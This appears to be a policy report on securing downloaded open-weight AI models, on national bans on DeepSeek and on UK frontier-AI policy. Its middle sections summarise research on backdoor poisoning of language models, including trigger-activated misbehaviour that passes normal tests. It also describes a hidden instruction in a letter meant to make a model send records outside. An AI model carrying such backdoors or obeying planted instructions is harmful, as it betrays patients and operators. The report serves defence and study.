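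Most open-weight models come without their training data, so the hospital may struggle to find a well-documented one. Under the British code, it can use a poorly documented model if it records its reasons, assesses the risk, adds protective controls and tells its users. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned, gives the example of a company that sells fraud-detection software. On a public sharing site, the company finds a model that raises fewer false alarms than any rival, but the model has no documentation and its developer cannot supply any. The company then takes these steps:

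1. It records how the model compares with the alternatives.
2. It scans the file for malicious code and tests whether manipulated inputs can fool the model.
3. It checks that using the model would be legal.
4. It tries the model on low-risk cases first and watches for unusual behaviour.
5. It hires former members of the team that built the model to help with testing.

A hospital could copy most of this, but it probably couldn't hire the engineers behind a leading Chinese model. Under the code, the hospital may make a risky choice but is responsible for it.

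Model-sharing sites seem to have few duties under the code, because DSIT says that organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in scope. But attackers have already distributed malicious models through sites such as Hugging Face, according to *AI Supply Chain*, a summary by GCSCC, a cyber security research centre at Oxford.

### Checking the file

Someone may have altered the file since the developer published it, or posted a different model under a similar name. To guard against this, DSIT requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the hospital calculates the hash of its own copy and compares it with the published one.

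Sotiropoulos recommends that developers post a model's hash on their own website and code repository as well as on the sharing site. If the hash were only on the sharing site, an intruder who replaced the model there could replace the hash too.

A matching hash shows only that the hospital has the file the developer published. If the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the hash will still match even though the model is compromised.

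The joint guidance also describes reproducible builds, in which developers publish the components and instructions so that users can build the product themselves and check that it matches the developer's version. This is practical for many ordinary programs, but for a leading language model it would mean repeating the whole training run with data that most developers keep private.

The AI Security Institute wants better methods of tracing a model's ancestry. With them, the hospital could tell whether an unfamiliar model is a renamed version of one it has already rejected. For now, the agencies advise keeping a registry of the exact versions that staff have verified, tested and approved.

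### Loading the model safely

Some model file formats can contain program code as well as weights. An attacker can add malicious code that runs when someone opens the file, so the hospital could lose control of a computer before it has asked the model a question. The agencies recommend using formats that cannot contain executable code, and settings that load only weights. They say these precautions rarely have significant downsides. They also cite 2025 research showing that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites without triggering the sites' security checks.

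Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. Fine-tuning the model, compressing it or removing some of its weights can break up the hidden code, but often makes the model worse. Specialised scanners can help, although the agencies warn that the scanners' effectiveness is hard to verify.

The software around the model needs checking too. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed a cryptocurrency miner as well. The agencies recommend scanning such software for malware and keeping a list of its components, so staff can find affected systems when someone reports a flaw.

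The joint guidance recommends quarantining outside data on isolated machines until automated tests are complete. The hospital could sensibly treat a downloaded model the same way.

### Testing for hidden behaviour

A model can behave badly even if its file is free of malware and comes from the real developer. For example, it could have a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker might add a backdoor by planting documents on websites that the developer uses for training, or by downloading a clean open-weight model, fine-tuning it and posting the altered copy. Checking the copy's hash against the original developer's would expose the change, but would not reveal a backdoor already present in the original.

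ETSI requires operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use and to test the whole system before putting it into service. It recommends independent security testers, who are becoming easier to find. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports that the number of AI security providers rose from 66 in a 2025 study to 111 in a 2026 one.

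The joint guidance recommends repeating performance tests throughout a model's life. The hospital could give the model the same set of letters every month and look for changes in its summaries. It would have to protect the letters and the reference summaries from tampering, or the comparison would be unreliable. The agencies also suggest running several models on the same task, since a compromised one may give different answers from the rest. They acknowledge that this takes more resources and may not be practical for lower-risk uses.

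### What the poisoning study found

Testing can find problems but cannot prove that a model has no backdoor. The best evidence on how little poisoned data an attacker needs is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

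One hundred documents did not work, but 250 were enough at every size. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not dilute the effect. On average, a poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens, so its share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data was tiny:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion tokens of training data ≈ 0.00016 per cent

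Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1 per cent, the share in one earlier study, poisoning the same model would take about 155,000 documents of this length. A fixed number of documents is much more worrying, because developers collect more public text for larger models, which gives attackers more places to plant the same few documents.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests only if a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests and scored about the same on standard tests, so the hospital's own evaluations could look normal.

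Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A trigger of ten lower-case letters, for example, could be any of about 141 trillion strings (26¹⁰). Testers also get little sign that they are close, because phrases that resembled the trigger generally did not activate the backdoor. Methods that search for signs of a backdoor inside the model may do better, and Souly and colleagues call for more work on them.

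The study does not show that today's leading models contain backdoors. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. The study tested only simple behaviours, and a more complicated one, such as making an AI agent take a harmful action in a particular situation, might need more poisoned data. It also did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training would survive post-training. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

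The risk of poisoning is a weak reason to prefer closed models. Their developers also train on public text, and Souly and colleagues reproduced the fine-tuning result on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. With an open model, the hospital can at least examine the weights or pay someone to do so.

### Limiting what the model can reach

Because testing cannot rule out a backdoor, the hospital has to limit the harm a bad model could do. ETSI requires operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs and to assess the risk of each. A model that summarises letters has to read them, but it doesn't need to send email, browse the web or change a patient's record. With only read access, a faulty model could not delete an allergy from the record, but it might leave the allergy out of a summary, so staff would still need to check important summaries against the original letters.

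These limits also help against prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in a document for an instruction. This can happen even to a model with no backdoor. A letter might contain a hidden line telling the model to send records to an outside address, but the model could not send them without a network connection.

The agencies recommend separating AI hardware from other parts of the network, as with any other equipment. ETSI also wants developers to manage the risk from unused features. For example, if the hospital needs only text, it has little reason to let the model accept images or audio.

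AI systems used to look for software flaws need tighter isolation because they handle attack techniques. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's cyber agency, gives network defenders guidance on flaws discovered by advanced AI. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* appears to summarise the same guidance, although it credits the British agency. It reports that organisations should limit what an AI system used to find flaws can access and ideally use it only in testing or development environments.

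### Logging and updating

Once the model is running, ETSI requires the hospital to log what users and the system do. It recommends analysing the logs for security breaches and unexpected behaviour, including signs of poisoned data. The hospital may find a backdoor this way that testing missed, but perhaps only after someone has used it. The logs can also contain patients' details, so the hospital has to protect them as carefully as the letters.

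Nobody else can change the hospital's copy, so test results stay valid for longer than with a hosted model, but flaws also remain until the hospital acts. ETSI requires developers to provide security updates where possible and to have a contingency plan where they can't. A developer that has abandoned an open model may do neither, so the hospital needs its own plan, including a way to restore an earlier version known to be safe.

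The hospital has to tell its users before installing an update. Sotiropoulos suggests giving them at least a month's notice and a chance to try the new version. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update like a new model and test its security again. Notice and testing take time, and a hospital that rushes them may fix a known flaw but introduce another it hasn't detected.

Updates to the surrounding software are more urgent. In one example, Sotiropoulos suggests fixing critical flaws in third-party components within 48 hours and moderate ones within 14 days. In December 2026, the NCSC advised patching internet-facing systems within hours, so even the 48-hour target looks slow for those systems. The hospital has more time if its model runs on an isolated network.

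### How countries' guidance compares

The documents differ more in their force than in their technical advice:

| Country | Main guidance | Mentions open models? | Requires checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | DSIT code and joint guidance | The code covers open-source models | Yes, for organisations that adopt the code |
| France and Germany | ETSI standard | Covers open-source models | Yes, for organisations that adopt the standard |
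| Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea | Joint guidance | Not by name, but covers ready-trained models and sharing sites | No, only advises |
| Singapore | Joint guidance and its own 2024 guidelines | The joint guidance covers them without naming them | The joint guidance only advises |

France and Germany did not sign the joint guidance. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt its standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not by itself oblige a hospital to comply, but a public buyer could require compliance in its contracts.

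The similarities are partly due to borrowing. ETSI based its standard on the British code and also cites the NCSC's 2023 guidelines for secure AI development and a paper from Germany's federal cyber agency. Nineteen international partners had endorsed the NCSC's guidelines. South Korea's National Intelligence Service signed the joint guidance on the country's behalf, endorsing its advice on using downloaded models safely.

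Ireland's cyber agency, the NCSC-IE, says in its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* that it fully supports the use of AI across the public sector and will use the assessment to revise its security guidance for public bodies.

Neither the code nor the joint guidance measures how much each step reduces the risk. There is also little research on open-source AI. The UK government's *A study of cybersecurity literature on open source software and AI* screened 14,561 academic records and found only 43 that met its criteria. It identified significant gaps in the evidence, especially on the governance of open-source AI before it reaches users.

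### Other people's copies

The hospital can follow all this advice and still fall victim to a criminal who has downloaded the same model. The guidance works only when the operator wants to prevent harm, and a criminal who operates a local copy has no reason to limit its permissions or report what is in the logs.

Sotiropoulos excludes the misuse of AI models from the implementation guide's scope but notes that access controls, monitoring and limits on the number of requests can reduce it. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot apply those controls to local copies. The code requires developers to test a model's security before release, but a model that is secure against tampering can still help someone attack a hospital.

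In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security institute in London, George Balston argues that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use the models routinely. Investigators can ask the company behind a hosted model for a suspect's account records, but if the suspect used a local copy, the only record of the requests may be on the suspect's own computer.

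## Bans on Chinese models compared with limits based on capability

The cyber agencies' guidance on running AI models does not list suppliers to avoid. Many governments have separately restricted DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, since January 2025, when it released its R1 model and its chatbot became popular. Most of these restrictions stop officials from using the app and the hosted service. Few apply to downloaded weights, and none would stop a criminal from using them.

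An origin-based restriction limits a model because of the country or company it comes from. It protects the model's users, who might otherwise send secrets to China, receive censored answers, install a model with hidden behaviour or come to depend on a foreign supplier. A capability-based restriction limits a model because of what it can do, whoever made it, and protects other people from users who might, for example, want help breaking into a hospital's network.

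### National restrictions since January 2025

The table lists the main measures by date. "No repeal reported" means that *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a January 2026 survey of regulators' responses, describes the measure without mentioning an end to it.

| Authority and date | Legal basis | Who is bound | Stated reason | Status | Copies run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
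| India, Finance Ministry, 29 January 2025 | Office memorandum | Officials using office devices | Confidentiality of government data | No repeal reported | Not addressed |
| Italy, data protection authority, 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law (GDPR) | DeepSeek | Privacy failings, including insecure storage in China | In force in January 2026 | Not covered |
| Taiwan, Ministry of Digital Affairs, 31 January 2025 | 2019 principles on products that endanger cyber security | Government agencies, public schools, state enterprises and critical infrastructure | Leaks of data across borders | In force, with a wider ban on Chinese AI applications by November 2025 | Not addressed |
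| Australia, Department of Home Affairs, 4 February 2025 | Protective Security Policy Framework | Federal bodies, except corporate ones such as Australia Post | Data collection and a foreign government's power over the data | Still listed in 2026 | Exempt in two states' versions |
| Canada, chief information officer, 7 February 2025 | Recommendation to departments | Nobody directly, but the federal IT agency applied it to mobile devices it manages | Privacy | No repeal reported | Names only the chatbot |
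| South Korea, privacy regulator, February to April 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | DeepSeek | Sending data abroad without consent | Downloads resumed in April 2025; case closed in November | Not covered |
| Germany, Berlin data protection commissioner, 27 June 2025 | GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act | Nobody; Apple and Google could refuse the request to remove the app | Unlawful transfers to China | App still available in January 2026 | Not covered |
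| Czech Republic, cyber security agency, 9 July 2025 | Cyber Security Act | Operators of critical and other important information systems | Chinese law, data collection and flaws in the app | No repeal reported | Exempt if cut off from DeepSeek's servers |

Japan also restricted ministries' use of the chatbot, the Netherlands banned it on civil servants' work devices, Belgium told federal staff to uninstall it, and Denmark's parliament banned it on the devices it issues. The UK has no general ban. The NCSC said using DeepSeek was a "personal choice" for the public but warned that anything people typed would go to China. The Department for Work and Pensions lets its staff use some language models but not DeepSeek.

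Some of these measures would apply equally to an American company. Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and later fined OpenAI €15 million. The Indian memorandum names both ChatGPT and DeepSeek and advises officials to avoid all such tools on office devices.

South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano, a Chinese company, without their consent. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete those prompts and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted, the recommendations would have the force of an official order. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy and resumed downloads on 28 April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information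 Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* dates the end of the case to 27 November. A company can satisfy rules about its conduct by making such changes, which would not exempt it from a ban based on its country of origin.

Origin matters more in Taiwan and the Czech Republic. *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, cites DeepSeek's Chinese origin as a reason for concern about leaks. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs order blocking use of DeepSeek products* lists the order as in force. In November 2025 a deputy minister said that government agencies could not use any AI application developed in China (Taipei Times, 2025). The security bureau had examined five Chinese tools and found cyber security risks and pro-Beijing propaganda.

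Australia's position is less clear. Home Affairs minister Tony Burke called the approach "country-agnostic", according to Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*, but the direction banning DeepSeek gives the company's exposure to a foreign government's orders as a reason. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists two other directions against named products, one on Chinese-owned TikTok and one on products from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Australia also has a more general test. Mallesons' *Not sensitive?*, a law firm's summary of later advice, reports that agencies may use generative AI products hosted by certified providers, OpenAI or Anthropic. Other products need an assessment of foreign ownership, control or influence.

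Most of the measures in the table name DeepSeek, so they do not apply to other Chinese developers. For example, the Czech warning and Australia's February direction do not cover Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite its strong results in AISI's hacking tests. Australia can now add products to a general Deny List, which federal bodies have had to follow since October 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). Extending this list is quicker than issuing separate bans, but somebody still has to add each product.

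### Whether the bans cover downloaded weights

The Czech national cyber security agency NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) covers DeepSeek's app, website and API. It exempts the company's open-source models if their source code is public, they run locally and they cannot communicate with servers used by DeepSeek or its affiliates. The agency included the API partly because another company's product might send data to DeepSeek without its users realising.

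Running a model locally does not by itself meet the last condition. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team at Masaryk University in Brno, notes that even a local model can send requests over the internet and leak data if administrators leave its outside connections open. Czech ministries must also follow a separate cabinet decision that, according to Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek*, banned the use of any DeepSeek products in state administration.

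The Australian department's summary of its direction refers to "products, applications and web services" and does not mention local copies. South Australia and Victoria applied the direction to their own agencies but exempt an open-source model if its whole codebase is available for inspection, it runs on a government system and "appropriate mitigations are in place". The South Australian Government's wording of the exemption is identical to that in the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline*.

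The conditions about code fit open-weight models poorly. Most of these models come without their training code, so on a strict reading few would qualify for the exemptions. The code that runs a model also reveals little about how it will behave, which depends mainly on the weights. The exemptions were probably meant to distinguish downloaded models from hosted services, but they use a test taken from ordinary software.

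Some Australian institutions drew the same distinction. Macquarie University in Sydney told staff on government-funded projects to remove DeepSeek products, and in the same message said it was exploring a secure version of DeepSeek's models on Microsoft's cloud. Jonathan Kummerfeld, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Sydney's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices* (2025), supported the ban but said Australia could use the science behind DeepSeek to build its own systems without the chatbot's risks.

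India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country could host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers after security checks. In Taiwan, an opposition legislator asked the government to clarify the scope of its ban (Taipei Times, 2025). Taiwanese officials planned to test whether DeepSeek sent data back to its own servers (TVBS News, *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns*, 2025). This is a reasonable concern about a badly configured local copy as well as the app.

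Two authorities have objected to the downloaded files themselves. Luxembourg's data protection authority advised people not to install DeepSeek's model files on their IT systems. In the United States, the University of Idaho followed Department of Energy requirements and banned DeepSeek's models, including downloadable open weights, on all devices the department owns. That ban shows that a government can extend a rule based on a model's origin to local copies on equipment it controls.

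### What American tests found

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and compared it with DeepSeek's models. The results include both hacking ability and censorship, so they bear on both kinds of rule. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on two cyber benchmarks:

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 version | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |
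| DeepSeek R1-0528, a later version | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Anthropic Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |

R1 was DeepSeek's newest reasoning model when most of the bans began, and it was the weakest at hacking in this group. Under a rule based on hacking ability, governments would have had little reason to single it out. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are much later models, so these scores are useful for comparing the two kinds of rule but not for judging the current danger.

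The benchmarks measure what a model could do to somebody else's computer, not whether it is safe to install on one's own.

To measure censorship, CAISI asked each model questions in four languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. R1-0528, which CAISI described as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. This bias is in the weights, so a ministry cannot remove it by disconnecting the server. It would matter more to officials working in Chinese in Taipei than to those working in English in Canberra. CAISI did not test Czech, Korean or Japanese.

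CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American business, and its results helped American developers by showing that their best models were ahead. Its censorship test looked only for the Chinese government's talking points, so it could not show whether American models repeat the US government's. Bias is less of a concern with the hacking scores because they come from benchmarks that other researchers use. CAISI also reported some results unfavourable to the United States. Kimi beat gpt-oss on CVE-Bench and had the highest score of all the models on one mathematics test.

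### One model in two places

Suppose a South Australian government department runs DeepSeek V4-Pro on its own servers to summarise planning applications. It has blocked the servers' outside connections, so no data goes to China. Censorship built into the model is unlikely to affect the summaries, although it could distort a briefing on Taiwan. The model could still contain a backdoor, and the department depends on DeepSeek for improved versions.

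The state's ban does not apply to this copy if the department meets the exemption's conditions. The department manages the remaining risks with ordinary checks on downloaded models and limits on what they can access. A ban like Idaho's would eliminate those risks by removing the model, and the department would have to find another model.

A capability-based limit would do little to protect the department from these risks. A model can be too weak at hacking to cross any threshold and still contain a backdoor or repeat propaganda. If the limit had kept V4-Pro's weights private, the department would also have lost a useful model, unless it could get the weights through managed access.

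A criminal could download the same files and use them to look for flaws in the department's network. The state's ban on DeepSeek would not stop the criminal, who uses neither a government device nor DeepSeek's service, and extending the ban to local copies would not help. Italy's order would not help either, because it covers DeepSeek's handling of Italians' data, and DeepSeek receives none in this case.

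Only a limit that came before publication could have kept the weights from the criminal, and DeepSeek would have had to obey it. The table compares the effects:

| Harm | Ban on the app and hosted service | Ban that includes local copies | Capability-based limit on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials send data to China | Prevents it on official devices | Prevents it on official devices | No effect on hosted services |
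| A local copy gives censored answers | No effect | Prevents it on official devices | No effect |
| A local copy contains a backdoor | No effect | Removes the risk from the banned supplier's models | No effect, unless the tests also look for backdoors |
| Government depends on a foreign supplier | Ends use of one supplier's service | Ends use of that supplier's models, but may increase reliance on another's | May increase reliance on closed models |
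| A criminal uses the model to hack | No effect | No effect | Prevents or delays it, if the developer complies |

### The case for origin-based rules

Governments can enforce a ban on Chinese models across their own equipment. The head of Australia's Home Affairs department can issue a direction that federal bodies must follow, and their IT staff can delete the DeepSeek app and block its website. This doesn't require DeepSeek's cooperation or any agreement on how much hacking ability is too much. Andrew Charlton, then the government's envoy for cyber security, said the main aim was to avoid exposing government systems to these applications, and a device ban can achieve that.

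Espionage is also a real risk. NÚKIB describes a campaign by APT31, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, against an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. The agency judged it highly likely that China would use the capabilities of DeepSeek's products for intelligence work. Chinese law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Another rule requires technology manufacturers to report security flaws to a Chinese ministry within two days and forbids them to tell foreign organisations. If this rule covers AI products, the Chinese state could learn of a weakness in another government's local copy before that government did, which is a reason to be cautious about the exemption for local copies too.

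Technical problems with DeepSeek's service added to these concerns. NÚKIB reports that the iPhone app sent some data without encryption. Shortly after R1's release, researchers also found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. These problems are evidence of poor security, not of spying, and could have occurred at a company from any country. The widely repeated worry that DeepSeek collected users' typing patterns turned out to be weaker than it looked. Its early privacy policy mentioned the practice, but the company told South Korean investigators that it had not collected this data and removed the reference.

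Restrictions on the public service have been harder to enforce than bans on official devices. When Italy acted, the app was already gone from local stores, but people could still use the website. Apple and Google kept the app in their German stores despite the Berlin commissioner's notices. Christakis argues that the commissioner was wrong to rely on the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad, because they do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from users. Italy's reliance on the duty to keep data secure was more precise. Worldwide, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release, while the company's market share in the West stayed low.

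### What origin-based rules leave out

A rule based on a model's country of origin does not restrict equally capable models from other countries. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss was better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.1 on both benchmarks. A criminal could download either model, but even a nationwide ban on Chinese models would not apply to gpt-oss.

Origin is also hard to establish. Anyone can fine-tune a DeepSeek model and publish it under a new name, or build it into their own product. NÚKIB expected Western companies with no business link to China to build DeepSeek's models into their products through the API. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief on Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), recommends that policymakers look closely at how people deploy these models. A rule based on deployment would treat the app, a copy on Microsoft's cloud and a copy on an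 isolated server differently. The better-drafted bans already do this in part.

Avoiding Chinese suppliers can deepen dependence on American ones, and Christakis and Raj think the restrictions in Europe may have done this. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords and an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said that Britain should not depend on Chinese open-source models "for obvious reasons" and that access to American models might be cut off again. He wanted the government to pay for a British model instead. The minister offered to raise the proposal with the department but said that Britain could gain more leverage from other parts of the AI industry, such as chips.

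One problem with capability-based rules is that the choice of test could favour one country's developers, even if the rule never mentions a country. A hypothetical rule might restrict the publication of any model that solved more than 45 per cent of the tasks on a cyber benchmark. Going by CAISI's scores, this rule would stop Kimi K2 Thinking and allow gpt-oss if the benchmark were CVE-Bench, but do the opposite if it were Cybench. Using several tests would reduce the problem, though officials would still have to decide how much each one counted.

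A government also needs power over the developer. The US government's June 2026 order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled access to its models. One peer in the Lords debate said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply, and another said security flaws had prompted the order. A third peer asked for a law letting AISI delay or block the launch of dangerous models in the UK. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own sectors. The proposed law would not have let AISI stop developers from publishing weights in China.

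## How UK policy on frontier risk changed after Bletchley

In June 2026 a minister told peers that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI risks, defending an approach that British governments had taken since 2023. Over those three years, ministers' public concern about severe risks from frontier AI rose, fell and rose again, but their position on open release changed much less. They seldom mentioned open release and never gave themselves the legal power to prevent it.

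### Official texts from 2023 to early 2025

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Labour took office under Keir Starmer in July 2024. These were the two governments' main statements:

| Date | Text | On severe risk | On open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Discussion paper on frontier AI, with a companion paper on future risks | Help with cyber and biological attacks; loss of human control | One imagined future in which capable open-source models cause serious harm, but no proposed rule |
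| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, agreed by 28 countries and the EU | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
| February 2024 | Government response on AI regulation | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding rules | Beneficial overall so far, but testing before release worth exploring for the most powerful models, including open ones |
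| July 2024 | King's Speech | "Appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models | Not mentioned |
| January 2025 | AI Opportunities Action Plan | Continued support for AISI | No recommendation on publishing the weights of dangerous models |
| 11 February 2025 | Refusal to sign the Paris summit statement | The statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" | Not among the UK's stated reasons |
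| 14 February 2025 | Renaming of AISI | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime | Not mentioned |

The government came closest to a policy on open release in February 2024, when ministers suggested that testing could come before release and that the results could affect how a developer released a model. They did not settle who would run the tests, what result would count against publishing the weights, or who could act on such a result. Neither that government nor its successor developed the idea in later texts.

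In the same month, a House of Lords committee concluded that the government had become "too focused on a narrow view of AI safety", according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), described a race between open and closed developers in which each side wanted rules that suited it. It asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. This advice gave ministers a reason to hesitate before limiting open release, because a limit could have looked like a favour to the closed companies.

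MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were more concerned that the voluntary system was not working. Some developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports that AISI could not get access to all of these models. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused. Its 2024 report, *Governance of AI*, also notes that ministers meant to keep the approach in their March 2023 white paper, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply, such as fairness and accountability. Regulators that oversee banks or medicines can apply those principles to the firms they supervise, but they have little oversight of a developer that posts a general-purpose model online.

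Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech repeated the commitment in vaguer words, and the accompanying list of bills included none on AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* later said officials were drafting a bill to address the public-safety risks of frontier AI while also supporting growth. In June 2026 a peer was still asking about "the promised AI Bill".

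In January 2025 Starmer's government shifted its emphasis to growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, made 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and wider use of AI. Clifford was familiar with the risks, having helped to organise the Bletchley summit.

The following month, the UK and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The UK's refusal is harder to interpret. One of its stated objections was that the text was too weak on security, though critics could see the refusal as a retreat from international cooperation on safety. The statement listed making AI open among its priorities, and the UK did not publicly object to that.

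Three days later Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new mandate therefore kept the risks on which the case against unrestricted release depends. AISI still raised the issue under its new name, publishing its main post on managing the risks of open-weight models six months later.

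### Regulation at the point of use

By the end of 2025 there was still no bill. In a December debate on AI safety recorded by Westminster Brief, a speaker who had worked for the communications regulator Ofcom argued that Britain could enforce rules on services provided by people but had no comparable way to enforce them on AI tools.

In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's public release if AISI judged that it posed a serious risk of helping people to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

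Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied on 14 January that AI "should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament. He pointed out that the Procurement Act 2023 can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector, that other laws protect against serious chemical and biological incidents, and that AISI works with developers to test and reduce risks. He did not name any power to delay or prohibit a release, which is good evidence that the government had none.

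Regulation at the point of use suits a known organisation with a licence or a reputation to lose, such as a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan. It works worst in the case that most worries the objectors, a person planning an attack with a downloaded model, because that person can run the model on a private computer and the authorities may learn about it only afterwards. Procurement law does not help either, since the attacker is not selling anything to the government.

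Ministers gave similar answers for the next five months. In March, Narayan said that AISI worked with companies to assess and manage the risks, and with "the national security community" to help AI contribute to growth, according to Parallel Parliament. On 15 April, ministers wrote to businesses about AI's growing ability to do skilled hacking, but addressed them as potential victims. On 28 April, Narayan answered another parliamentarian's question about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He said that AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading companies, and that the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. The phrase allows exceptions, but he did not describe any.

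He also said that AISI's findings led to changes in models before deployment. That is the best argument for the voluntary approach, but it applies mainly to companies that give AISI access to their models before release.

In the Commons on 20 May, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that AISI's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan said some of those images were illegal under existing law. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan's reply, as recorded on Westminster Brief, did not mention a bill. He said the government had delivered 75 per cent of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and that AI was helping to revive productivity.

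In a Lords debate two weeks later, a peer contrasted this with the government's work on cyber security. The peer said ministers were passing a cyber security law that covered many sectors but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). The peer argued that the UK hesitated because it feared slowing growth and saw Europe as a warning.

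### The American restrictions on Anthropic

Later that month, the US government's order on Anthropic's models showed what a government with power over a developer could do. The minister told the Lords on 16 June that Mythos and Fable, a version of the same model with more safeguards, were by then unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. In the same exchange, recorded by Westminster Brief, she emphasised that AISI had tested both before their launch.

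One peer replied that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this, and said the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. If the peer was right, AISI's early access let it find a problem but gave the government no way to delay the release.

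The episode supports two opposite policies on open weights. A minister worried about dangerous models could see the order as a reason to keep weights closed, so that someone can still withdraw the models, while one worried about dependence on the United States could see it as a reason to support open models, which Washington cannot switch off.

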